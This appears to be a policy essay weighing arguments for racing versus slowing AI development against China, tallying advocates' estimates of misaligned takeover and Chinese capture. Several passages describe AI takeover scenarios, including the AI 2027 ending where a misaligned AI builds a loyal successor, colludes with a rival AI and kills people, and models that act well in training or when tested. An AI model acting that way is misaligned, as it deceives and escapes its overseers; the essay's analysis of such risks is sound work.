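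His company made the same case to policymakers in May. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls the prospect of CCP leadership in AI "among the greatest threats" to a good outcome, which leaves room for misalignment to rank higher. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, arguing that in a neck-and-neck race companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. *2028* describes two scenarios for that year but gives no odds for either. In one, tighter export controls protect the American lead, and in the other, China catches up.

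Anthropic also offers evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. An American government center found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Obeying malicious users makes a model dangerous but not more likely to escape from its makers, so this second finding is better evidence about misuse than about m. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and accuses them of copying American models, which gives it a commercial interest in the controls it recommends.

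In October 2023 Amodei told the podcast host Logan Bartlett that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization might be between 10% and 25%. In September 2025, at an Axios event, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He gave no probability of a Chinese win with either estimate. The 2023 estimate combined failures of the model itself with misuse by people or nation-states and with conflict between them, so it may already include some of the danger from China and cannot simply be used as m.

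Assume a is still 10% for racing and 30% for slowing alone, and that slowing halves m. If all of Amodei's 25% is takeover, racing is better only if v is below about 0.33. If only ten points of it are takeover, racing is better if v is below about 0.74. Someone with a v of 0.5 would therefore slow down on the first reading and race on the second. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, has been a little more specific. Mason reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, but this too is an isolated estimate.

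There are good reasons to doubt that racing would produce the lead this argument requires. Aschenbrenner told Patel that a three-month lead would be "incredibly dangerous". Anthropic estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead, and Trump puts the lead at about a year. China can also narrow a lead by taking American technology. On September 8, 2026, American agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Aschenbrenner himself thought that without far better security China could steal the algorithms, in which case faster American progress would also speed up the CCP.

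Talk of a race may also start one, as Rendall and colleagues fear, and *Against Aschenbrenner* makes that complaint about *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner recognized some of the danger. He told Patel that he would not want to "wake up the CCP more", and he expected that Washington might have to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its data centers, which he called a terrible option.

Even a long lead over China improves safety only if someone gives up part of it. The companies are also racing each other, so one whose American competitor is two months behind has little room to slow down even if China is two years behind. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project because he thought no laboratory in a private race could hold back for three months or move most of its computing power to alignment. Patel asked what the point of beating a top-down state was if doing so meant handing the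 most important technology to a top-down government. Aschenbrenner replied that the alternative was worse, because a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Both fears are about authoritarian control at home, which a lead over China does nothing to prevent.

This route depends on whether the leader would actually slow down. In May, Anthropic prioritized tighter chip controls, action against copying, and faster adoption of AI in democracies, all of which build or use a lead without giving up any of it for caution. In September, Amodei asked the industry to start using the lead to be more cautious.

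Anthropic also weakens the argument by warning that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. If there is no such line, democracies could reverse a Chinese lead, so lasting capture is less likely than China getting ahead. Aschenbrenner's view that months could decide everything makes lasting capture much more likely, but it also makes an undetected American mistake much harder to correct.

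### A Chinese win would outweigh everything else

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues for racing without claiming that takeover is unlikely. At a Breitbart News event in Washington on September 8, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", and that the large American defense budget would not protect the country. The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's account, and Semafor reported the same warning in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). On slowing down, he said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). In June he had already called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

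Vice President J. D. Vance was less certain. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He wondered whether Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI if the United States paused and China did not. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of which is a takeover by misaligned AI brought on by such a race, so he knew of the other danger. He gave no indication of how likely he thought either danger was.

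These remarks are about v and about how China would respond. Taken at face value, "nothing else would matter" means that a Chinese win would be a total loss, as a misaligned takeover would be, so v is 0. The formula then becomes (1 − m) × (1 − a), and a percentage point of m counts about as much as one of a. Someone with these values should care a great deal about takeover and should race only if, roughly, racing reduces a by more than it increases m.

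m hardly matters only if v is well below 0. In the most favorable case for slowing, where it eliminates m and raises a from 10% to 30%, racing is still better at a v of −1 unless m exceeds 50%, and at a v of −2 unless m exceeds 86%. A v of −1 means that a Chinese-controlled superintelligence would be as much worse than takeover as a superintelligence under accountable control would be better. Neither Bessent nor Vance said anything so extreme. Whether anybody should believe that claim depends on what life under such a regime would be like and whether the regime could ever end.

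Bessent's reasoning applies just as well to misaligned AI. If a misaligned American system took power from humanity, nothing else would matter either, and the defense budget would be equally useless. The possibility of a total loss to China is therefore no reason to ignore the possibility of a total loss to misaligned AI. It is also unclear how literally he meant his words. The Straits Times noted that he appeared to be addressing Americans who object to data centers near their homes, and a speaker would naturally describe the stakes to that audience in the strongest terms.

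The prediction that China won't pause is a more serious argument, but it counts only against a unilateral slowdown. It is also a claim about Chinese behavior, and Vance's own answer on that point was a question. Bessent did not estimate the chance that China would follow an American pause. In the earlier example, that chance had to exceed 50% for someone with a v of 0 to be justified in slowing first. By November he was describing a dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence that would cover model testing and serious incidents, though with no commitment to slow, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). An official who cared only about winning would have little use for such talks, so Bessent presumably gives m some weight.

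Trump's words imply a different argument for racing from that of his Treasury secretary, Bessent. "A very bad position" is a much milder description of losing than "nothing else would matter", and it would fit a v well above 0. Trump's case for racing needs m to be tiny, so evidence that AI takeover was likely ought to change his mind. The same evidence would move Bessent less if he really thinks nothing could be worse than a Chinese win. It might even strengthen Aschenbrenner's wish for a lead, while making it more urgent to use that lead to work on safety.

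### The weights side by side

The table gives each advocate's stated number or, if there is none, the nearest ranking or description. All the advocates say or imply that a Chinese win would be bad, but none says whether it would be better or worse than a misaligned takeover, which is the comparison that v measures.

| Advocate | Takeover (m) | Chinese win (a) | How bad a Chinese win is (v) | Effect of slowing down |
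|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | No number; close to zero by implication | No number; the greatest AI risk | Very bad; no comparison with takeover | No number; helps China and makes nobody safer |
| Aschenbrenner, 2021–2024 | Reportedly 5% in 2023; no number in the 2024 chapter | No number; China can compete, especially by theft | "We risk it all"; perhaps permanent; no comparison | No number; reckless from a short lead, useful from a long one |
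| Vance, May 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Americans "enslaved"; no comparison | Doesn't know whether China would also pause |
| Bessent, June–September 2026 | Nothing | No number; the "biggest risk" on AI | "Nothing else would matter"; no comparison | No number; "China won't pause" |
| Trump, September 2026 | No concern; a "hoax" | No number; America leads by about a year | "A very bad position"; no comparison | No number; fear of AI could serve China |
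| Amodei and Anthropic, to mid-2026 | 10–25% (2023) and 25% (2025), for disasters of several kinds | No number; "among the greatest threats" | Very bad; no comparison | No number; stopping is untenable, but a lead would allow more care |

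## What weights do advocates of slowing down give?

Advocates of slowing down have published more probabilities than advocates of racing, and nearly all of those probabilities concern losing control of AI. Advocates who think a superintelligence would escape almost any builder can consistently leave out the other weights. They don't need to estimate the chance of a Chinese victory, because China could not win either. Others think humanity will more likely than not keep control, and they can't leave out a and v so easily.

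### When no builder can win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarizes their reasons. They say that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level, that the goals developers specify in training will stop governing a system once it can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot look inside a neural network and read its plans, because they grow it instead of designing it.

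Yudkowsky refuses to turn this into a percentage. Soares called the death of everyone on the planet "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The book's claim is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, whereas a forecast like his also has to allow for the chance that nobody does.

Suppose m is 95% whoever builds the superintelligence. An American superintelligence is then worth 0.05 on average and a Chinese one 0.05 × v, so unless v is negative, the builder's nationality changes the average value by at most 0.05. The scale doesn't include a world in which nobody builds a superintelligence, but a person who values that world at more than a twentieth of the good outcome would prefer it to either.

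If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a Chinese superintelligence would kill Americans as surely as an American one, so it wouldn't be enough for America to stop alone. They need an effective worldwide ban. In a 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky proposed limits on computing power, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centers, and said governments should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange. This ranks takeover as worse than nuclear war but doesn't indicate v.

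Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause. His essay *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024) replied to Amodei's "entente" and similar proposals. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can. Tegmark argued that the entente fails whatever one's geopolitical preferences, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He called the result a suicide race, which both sides lose if either finishes. He wanted each country to set binding safety standards and develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular purposes.

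A reader asked what would persuade Tegmark to support the entente, such as compelling evidence that China was determined to race. Tegmark named no such evidence and rejected the premise. He replied that neither country needs an agreement to hold back, because the CCP has no more interest than Washington in handing its power to an uncontrollable AI. He said leaders in both countries had not yet seen this because of a disinformation campaign comparable to the tobacco industry's. His argument therefore depends on Chinese leaders' estimate of m as well as his own. If they come to agree with him, a falls without a treaty, but if they think m is 5%, self-interest may lead them to go ahead.

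### The authors of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded the AI Futures Project. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that he put the chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. In April 2025 he, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company automates its own research while a Chinese rival is only months behind. When the company's researchers find signs that their newest system is misaligned, a small committee must decide whether to keep using it, and the scenario has a separate ending for each choice.

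In the race ending, the committee carries on because it fears China. The system designs a successor loyal to it rather than to the company. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a sham peace between their countries, and after a few years of rapid growth the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the company locks down the suspect system, brings in outside researchers, and returns to weaker models whose reasoning people can follow. The government pools the country's computing power to preserve its lead. The company eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, and this system makes a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart, which betrays the CCP.

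The slowdown ending is an attempt at prediction, not a recommendation, and it is closer to Aschenbrenner's plan of spending part of a lead on safety than to a treaty. The CCP does not control an obedient superintelligence in either ending, because China's system is misaligned in both. The scenario therefore illustrates how a race can raise m, but it does not show authoritarian capture by China. The slowdown ending still leaves enormous power with a handful of Americans.

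Kokotajlo's 70% covers more than takeover, but suppose m is 70% and, as in the earlier example, slowing down unilaterally raises a from 10% to 30%. A person who thinks capture is as bad as takeover should then slow down if doing so lowers m by at least about nine percentage points. In the earlier example, where m started at 20%, no reduction in m was enough to justify slowing down.

Alexander reaches a similar policy by another route in *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He sees a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as partly misaligned AI, AI that obeys a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered plague on the way. The second figure is the closest any of these advocates comes to stating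 *a*, but it is only an upper limit because it includes several other disasters and the abhorrent regime could be American.

He is also less worried than most people about dictators. He thinks things would probably go fine in most cases even if somebody used superintelligence to seize power, because a secure ruler in a world of plenty would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people are not that sadistic. He was discussing coups by companies and governments in general, with the United States most in mind. If he thinks the same of the CCP, his v is well above 0.

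Alexander also estimates that the chance of doom differs by 20 percentage points between a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work, and a mediocre team that its company rushes. If that meant m was 30% under racing and 10% under slowing, while a was 10% under racing and 30% under slowing, the two policies would tie at a v of 0, and slowing would be better at any higher v. But the gap reflects the team's quality as well as the time it has, so it probably overstates the effect of a slowdown alone.

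He is more cautious about pauses themselves. He thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger, perhaps for centuries, and he puts the risk only a few points higher without one. He gives a 15% chance that talks with China would produce a well-designed pause if the United States sought one now, and a 40% chance that the two countries will agree on one before it is too late. Using what he calls fake numbers, he estimates that during a 30-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. He still thinks such a pause would probably be worthwhile, partly because it might make dictatorship less likely, and he considers a pause of about five years an easy choice.

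The AI Futures Project has since begun to recommend policies. Larsen and others published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, and Rendall and colleagues cite it among proposals for international limits on superintelligence or a worldwide moratorium. Lifland later called for a pause but would resume development if talks fail, which suggests that he gives some weight to the risk of a Chinese-controlled superintelligence.

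### The case that racing is against a country's own interest

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against racing while granting, for most of the argument, the race camp's main premises: AGI is feasible soon, it could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, it matters a great deal who gets it, and rivals may be racing. They consider only a country's own interest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and change two of its payoffs. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes by preference.

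| Payoff to a country | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4, reduced to 3 | 2, reduced to 1 |

Advocates of slowing down lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing makes several catastrophes more likely. Besides misaligned takeover, they list deliberate misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, smaller shocks that add up to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI that each person accepts voluntarily. Solving alignment directly removes only the risk of misaligned takeover. Most of the others require laws, treaties or institutional changes, and legislatures cannot work ten times faster to keep up with technology that does.

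A race also makes alignment research less effective. Much of this research consists of tests for dangerous behavior, and a test that shows a system is unsafe helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers also have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

Advocates of slowing down reduce the payoff from 4 to 3 for racing against a rival who holds back, because a decisive advantage may be out of reach. It might require a very long lead, and rivals could prevent it by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centers. An intelligence explosion might provide the lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result, in which case no country would have the advantage.

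With these changes, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because in the revised table racing is never worse than holding back and is still better when the rival races, 1 against 0. The case against racing therefore needs their further claim that a country can influence its rival's choice. They argue that racing provokes the rival, and that cooperation with verification, and perhaps threats of sabotage, could hold it back. They take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race regardless.

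That 0 is also where v enters their argument. It ranks falling behind a rival below a mutual race with a raised risk of extinction, which is roughly what Bessent's remarks imply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, but they set the point aside even though it would strengthen their case. They therefore argue on the race camp's terms, but the most detailed academic case against racing does not estimate v, the value on which the two camps are supposed to differ.

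The same two philosophers and the political scientist Matthew Rendall later ranked the dangers. They warn that a race could end in defeat, war, or the loss of control over AI, and say that the last "could be far worse" than the others. But they call Aschenbrenner's fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable, because a superintelligence would supply so much power to coerce and manipulate. In the formula's terms, their v seems to be above 0, though they don't say by how much. They add that an American monopoly might empower a dictator at home, which would raise the value of a even if China lost.

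The possibility of defeat is a reason not to race only if racing makes the rival more dangerous, since a country that holds back can be overtaken too. Advocates of slowing down fear that American rhetoric will have this effect. Their argument about war is stronger. A race would lead militaries to automate decisions sooner, perhaps including nuclear launches, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Neither side can count the other's AI capabilities as it can count missiles, so both might enter a crisis expecting to win. A government that saw its rival's AI improving itself rapidly might also strike first.

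Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would start a war, especially against a nuclear power, over something they regard as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a race would make a conflict over Taiwan more likely.

### What AI researchers tell surveys

Advocates are a self-selected group, so surveys of ordinary researchers are a useful check on their estimates of m. In fall 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)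 reports that the 1,321 people who received that wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Answers are sensitive to wording, since a version that named human inability to control AI as the cause got a higher median, 10%, even though it described a narrower event.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10% and that the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The group invited nearly 20,000 researchers, of whom about one in ten replied, and analyzed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate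 the incidents of 2026.

These figures fall on both sides of the earlier limit of about 10.5%. Below that limit, a person with a v of 0.5 should race even if slowing down removed the whole risk. The 2023 median is well below the limit, the 2024 median is almost at it, and the mean in both surveys is above it. The survey question may also cover more than m, since some respondents could count a permanent world dictatorship as severe disempowerment.

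Well-known researchers' estimates also depend on the outcome and period they cover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats a published estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to warn about AI, of a 50% chance of extinction through loss of control. In September 2026, according to International Business Times Australia, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate it. The two figures are compatible if much of the danger comes after the first ten years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave no number but described a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

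There seems to be no comparable survey about a CCP-controlled superintelligence. In the 2023 survey, more than half of respondents thought authoritarian population control through AI warranted substantial or extreme concern, but Grace and colleagues asked for a level of concern, not a probability, and did not ask about China specifically.

A study by MIT researchers comes nearer. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes three rounds of anonymous questions put to 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, including the centralization of power. The experts put the chance that centralization would cause a catastrophe by 2030 above 10%, even with cost-effective precautions, and 23.5% of them named it among their top three concerns. But the study counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, and power could centralize in a company or a democratic government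 as well as in Beijing, so its figure can't serve as the value of a. AI researchers would also be an odd group to ask, because a depends on espionage, chip supply and Chinese politics as well as on technology.

Surveys about policy don't supply these weights. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that nearly 40% favored slowing in a smaller poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. Most of the 103 saw the main dangers in how people would use AI and in its effects on society, not in AI that escapes control. A person can want a slowdown because of those dangers and still have quite a low m.

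### Replies to the high estimates

Some critics reply that the estimates are unscientific. Andreessen complained in 2023 that people who predict doom offer no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when the danger is near. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and not an ally of his, also asks for falsifiable claims in Scripps News. The objection is fair when figures like 95% or 70% are given as if somebody had measured them, but Andreessen's confident claim that AI will never want to kill anyone is no easier to falsify in advance. Parts of the advocates' argument are testable, including whether training gives systems aims that nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues point out that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior. That is evidence that developers cannot yet check what they have built, though not that such a system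 could take over.

Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one of the mechanisms, in which an AI designs and releases a lethal virus. He compared the task to assembling Legos without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Soares replies that an AI could use an automated laboratory. Xing's objection counts more against quick extinction by plague than against m as a whole, because m also includes futures in which people survive but hold no power.

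Some race advocates instead question the motives of those who want to slow down. Mint's *America versus China* reports that Trump called the September proposal to slow down a "sick conspiracy" against AI, and that analysts at the data firm PitchBook saw AI companies' safety appeals as market strategy. Amodei and Altman do have commercial interests, but Kokotajlo gave his estimate after leaving OpenAI, and the thousands of researchers in the surveys do not share a product to protect.

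Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came closest to accepting the risk and racing anyway. Ordering the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*. He ranked the risks explicitly, but he was talking about military systems that sometimes misbehave, not a superintelligence that seizes power. A stronger reply is that even if m is high, slowing down probably would not lower it much, because researchers need advanced systems to study and to help them with alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this reply before arguing against it.

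### How complete are the slowdown camp's weights?

It is mostly true that this camp often states m but seldom a or v. Kokotajlo and Alexander give numbers for catastrophe, but Yudkowsky refuses to, and neither academic paper offers its own estimate. Nobody gives a separate number for a or v. The camp does compare the two dangers in words, as Rendall and colleagues do, while the race advocates avoided that comparison.

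| Advocate | Takeover (m) | Chinese win (a) | How bad a Chinese win is (v) | Effect of slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2023–2026 | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods; no percentage | Nothing; the builder's nationality is irrelevant | Nothing; takeover is worse than nuclear war | No number; a worldwide ban is needed |
| Tegmark, October 2024 | No number; control will not be ready in time | No number; the CCP has its own reasons to hold back | His argument is meant to hold at any v | No number; each country gains by holding back |
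| Kokotajlo, 2024–2025 | 70%, for disasters of several kinds | No number; China's AI is misaligned in both endings | No comparison | No number; averts extinction in the scenario |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | 20% | At most 30%, a figure that includes other disasters | No number; a dictator's rule would "probably" go fine | 20 points between careful and rushed work; a pause itself changes the risk by a few points |
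| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025 | No number; one of five catastrophic risks | No number; a decisive advantage is less likely than racers think | Granted to be very bad; extinction may be substantially worse | No number; lowers several risks and makes the rival less likely to race |
| Rendall and colleagues, 2026 | No number; uncertain but serious | No number; the United States could lose a race | A reasonable fear, but losing control "could be far worse" | No number; avoids provoking China and gives safety research more time |

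## How bad would a dictator's superintelligence be, compared with one nobody controls?

None of the advocates in the two tables gave a figure for v, although in the worked example racing was better if v was below about 0.47 and slowing was better if it was above. Arguments for a low v depend mostly on how long the regime would last, while arguments for a high v depend mostly on what life under it would be like.

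### Why such a regime might never end

Past totalitarian regimes were brutal but fairly short-lived, which the economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), thought was the best thing anyone could say for them. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began to move toward a market economy. Hitler's Reich ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or these three just happened to be.

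Superintelligence could remove each of those endings. Stalin and Mao died, but a ruler with superhuman medicine and bodyguards might not. Foreign armies defeated Hitler, but they could hardly defeat a state whose weapons were decades ahead of theirs. Regimes also fall when their servants stop obeying. As Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-enabled coups*, even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. If AI systems did those jobs, a mutiny or a general strike would achieve little. Conspirators wouldn't get far either, because AI could read every message and listen to every conversation without the large networks of informers that secret police needed in the last century.

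In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan (2008) gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge during the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits that the estimate involves guesswork, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2008). The estimate covers every route to world dictatorship, with or without AI, so it can't serve as a value for *a*, but it is useful to compare with the worked example, in which 8 futures out of a hundred ended in capture under racing and 27 under slowing alone. If capture means rule on anything like Caplan's timescale, a person who accepts those figures must think that superintelligence makes lasting tyranny much more likely than he did.

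The number of people such a regime would kill is not the best reason for a low v. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in less than a century. At that rate they would need about 8,000 years to kill as many people as are alive today.

The loss of moral progress may matter more. Most societies once accepted slavery and denied women a say in government. These practices changed partly because dissenters could argue and organize somewhere. A regime that detected every dissenter early could enforce its rulers' moral opinions indefinitely. If later generations would have found those opinions badly mistaken, people might be healthy, prosperous and even content, and still lose most of what the future could have offered. On this view, v can be close to 0 even if the regime is not very cruel.

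v usually falls below 0 only if the dictator is cruel on a vast scale. Losing freedom and moral progress makes capture about as bad as takeover but not worse, because extinction ends them just as thoroughly. But a future civilization could contain far more minds than are alive now, many of them perhaps digital, and a sadistic or vengeful ruler could make enormous numbers of them suffer for as long as he ruled. Writers on the long-term future call this an s-risk, or suffering risk. Someone who gives it even a small probability under capture, and a much smaller one under takeover, may well have a negative v.

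### Life under the regime

One reason to set v high is that most people would probably still be alive. About 1.4 billion people live under CCP rule today. Most of them work, marry and raise children much as people do elsewhere, and presumably few would choose to die instead.

Survival also leaves room for change. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, a commenter in the thread *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that even a tyrant who killed most of humanity would leave the possibility of a better world later, whereas extinction would not. That possibility is small if superintelligence closes off every way a dictatorship can end, as the argument from permanence holds. But change can also come from inside a ruling party. Chinese life improved after Mao under Deng, a Communist leader, without anyone overthrowing the Party.

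Alexander's point that a secure ruler has little reason to be brutal could also apply to the CCP. If everybody knew that rebellion was impossible, the police could ignore criticism and use drones to stop only the few people who turned to violence. Superintelligent planners could probably also avoid blunders like Mao's Great Leap Forward, which was followed by famine. But the historical evidence that secure rulers are less brutal is mixed. The great relaxations in the Soviet Union and China came after a dictator's death, under successors who had seen the results of his rule, and a ruler who never died would have no successor. Freedom to criticize the government would also be worth less if criticism could never change anything.

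Some people doubt that a dictator with superintelligence would keep humanity around. Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and one participant in the LessWrong thread thought that Hitler, without that need, might well have replaced more than 95% of humanity with something he preferred. Another answered that most human wants beyond the physical ones are about other people, such as wanting to be loved or feared, so a dictator would want people to exist. The first replied that AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than human ones. Nobody can test this yet, but expecting humanity to survive under a dictator means assuming something about what he would want. That assumption is probably safer for a government that sees itself as serving a nation than for one man who has seized the world.

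### Would a misaligned AI be a better ruler?

The thread was a response to Tom Davidson's research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). AI takeover is the zero point of the scale, and most discussions treat it as extinction or something close to it. Davidson, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, asked whether it might be milder. He compared a misaligned AI that takes over the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do the same. He called the note rough and said he was not very confident in it, but he leaned toward thinking the AI would be less bad.

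He first compares the average character of AIs and people. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people, who can still benefit from bad behavior that nobody sees. Developers can choose what to reward in an AI, and can monitor its actions constantly and its thinking to some extent. Current models seem to him much nicer, more patient and more honest than people. He therefore expects a typical AI to meet human moral standards better than a random person would.

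But a typical AI wouldn't take over the world, and neither would a typical human. An AI that takes over has values its developers failed to control. We also know far less about the range of possible AI values than about the range of human ones, so the worst AIs could be worse than the worst people. Davidson thinks this weakens his case only moderately. In his view, seizing power mainly shows that an AI will not accept correction, and such an AI might still have learned to care about things that people recognize as good. The people most likely to seize the world are narcissistic, manipulative and callous, and some would be sadistic or vengeful. An AI would have little reason to hurt people for its own satisfaction. It would also be less likely to make a disastrous mistake, although a human ruler who took AI advice could avoid mistakes equally well.

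Davidson sees a serious weakness in his own argument. Future models will probably do most of their final training on automated tasks such as writing software, with rewards for finishing the work rather than for kindness. An AI trained this way might use the future for something with almost no value to people, even if it felt no malice.

One of Davidson's critics on LessWrong argued that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended, as when a system meant to identify tumors learns to identify rulers instead. Almost no competent human wants humanity to go extinct, but many of the goals an AI might learn by accident would lead to it. Another critic added that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training to earn the reward, whatever its goals, so good behavior there is little evidence of what it would do with power. At least one reader came away from Davidson's arguments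 thinking that human takeover would be better in expectation than AI takeover.

Another commenter thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Davidson had conceded that the difficulty of alignment affects how likely a takeover is, but the commenter argued that it also affects how bad the takeover would be, so v and m are linked. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, capture 0.6 and accountable control 1. If alignment is hard and an AI that took over would kill everyone, takeover is worth 0 and v is 0.6, so slowing is better in the worked example. If alignment is easy enough that the AI would keep most of its good values, takeover might be worth 0.7. Capture is then worse than takeover, v falls to about −0.33, and racing is better even if m and a are unchanged.

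People who think alignment is hard are therefore likely to have a higher m and a higher v, both of which favor slowing. People who think it is easy are likely to have lower values of both. A disagreement about one technical question can therefore make their views on racing differ more than their estimates of m would suggest. None of the race advocates quoted earlier relies on this argument, and it would be awkward for them because they would have to say that AI takeover isn't so bad.

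Davidson's comparison applies only partly to the CCP. He considers a human ruler selected for ambition from among billions of people. Chinese leaders also needed ambition to reach the top, but they did not have to seize the world, and they answer to colleagues in a large organization. A superintelligence controlled by the Party as a whole would probably be less dangerous than one controlled by a lone usurper, at least until someone used it to remove the other leaders.

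### Is a Chinese win worse than an American one?

Race advocates mostly compare a Chinese win with an American win, not with an AI takeover. That comparison concerns the gap between v and 1 in the formula. Tomás B. (2025), a citizen of neither country, noted in a short LessWrong post, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, that Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Altman seem to treat the American win as better without defending the assumption. He asked what life would be like for a foreigner under each system. Commenters disagreed widely in dozens of replies.

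The best defense of an American win was that voters, courts, a free press and independent organizations can each limit what an American president or company does, while the Party has no comparable limits. Chinese censorship would also make it harder for the rest of the world to learn about accidents or reckless decisions during development. Another commenter emphasized that elections would give America several chances to change direction before anything became permanent. If AI destroyed the economic position of ordinary people, they could vote for a very different government. He also thought that the repression of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang went beyond anything America has done to its own citizens, and he considered this a bad sign in a government that might decide the future of civilization.

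Others thought China would share the wealth more fairly, since American productivity has grown for decades while working-class wages stagnated. Xi Jinping has campaigned for "common prosperity", but he has also opposed what he calls welfarism and favored investing in national strength over supporting consumers. He might change his mind if AI made China far richer.

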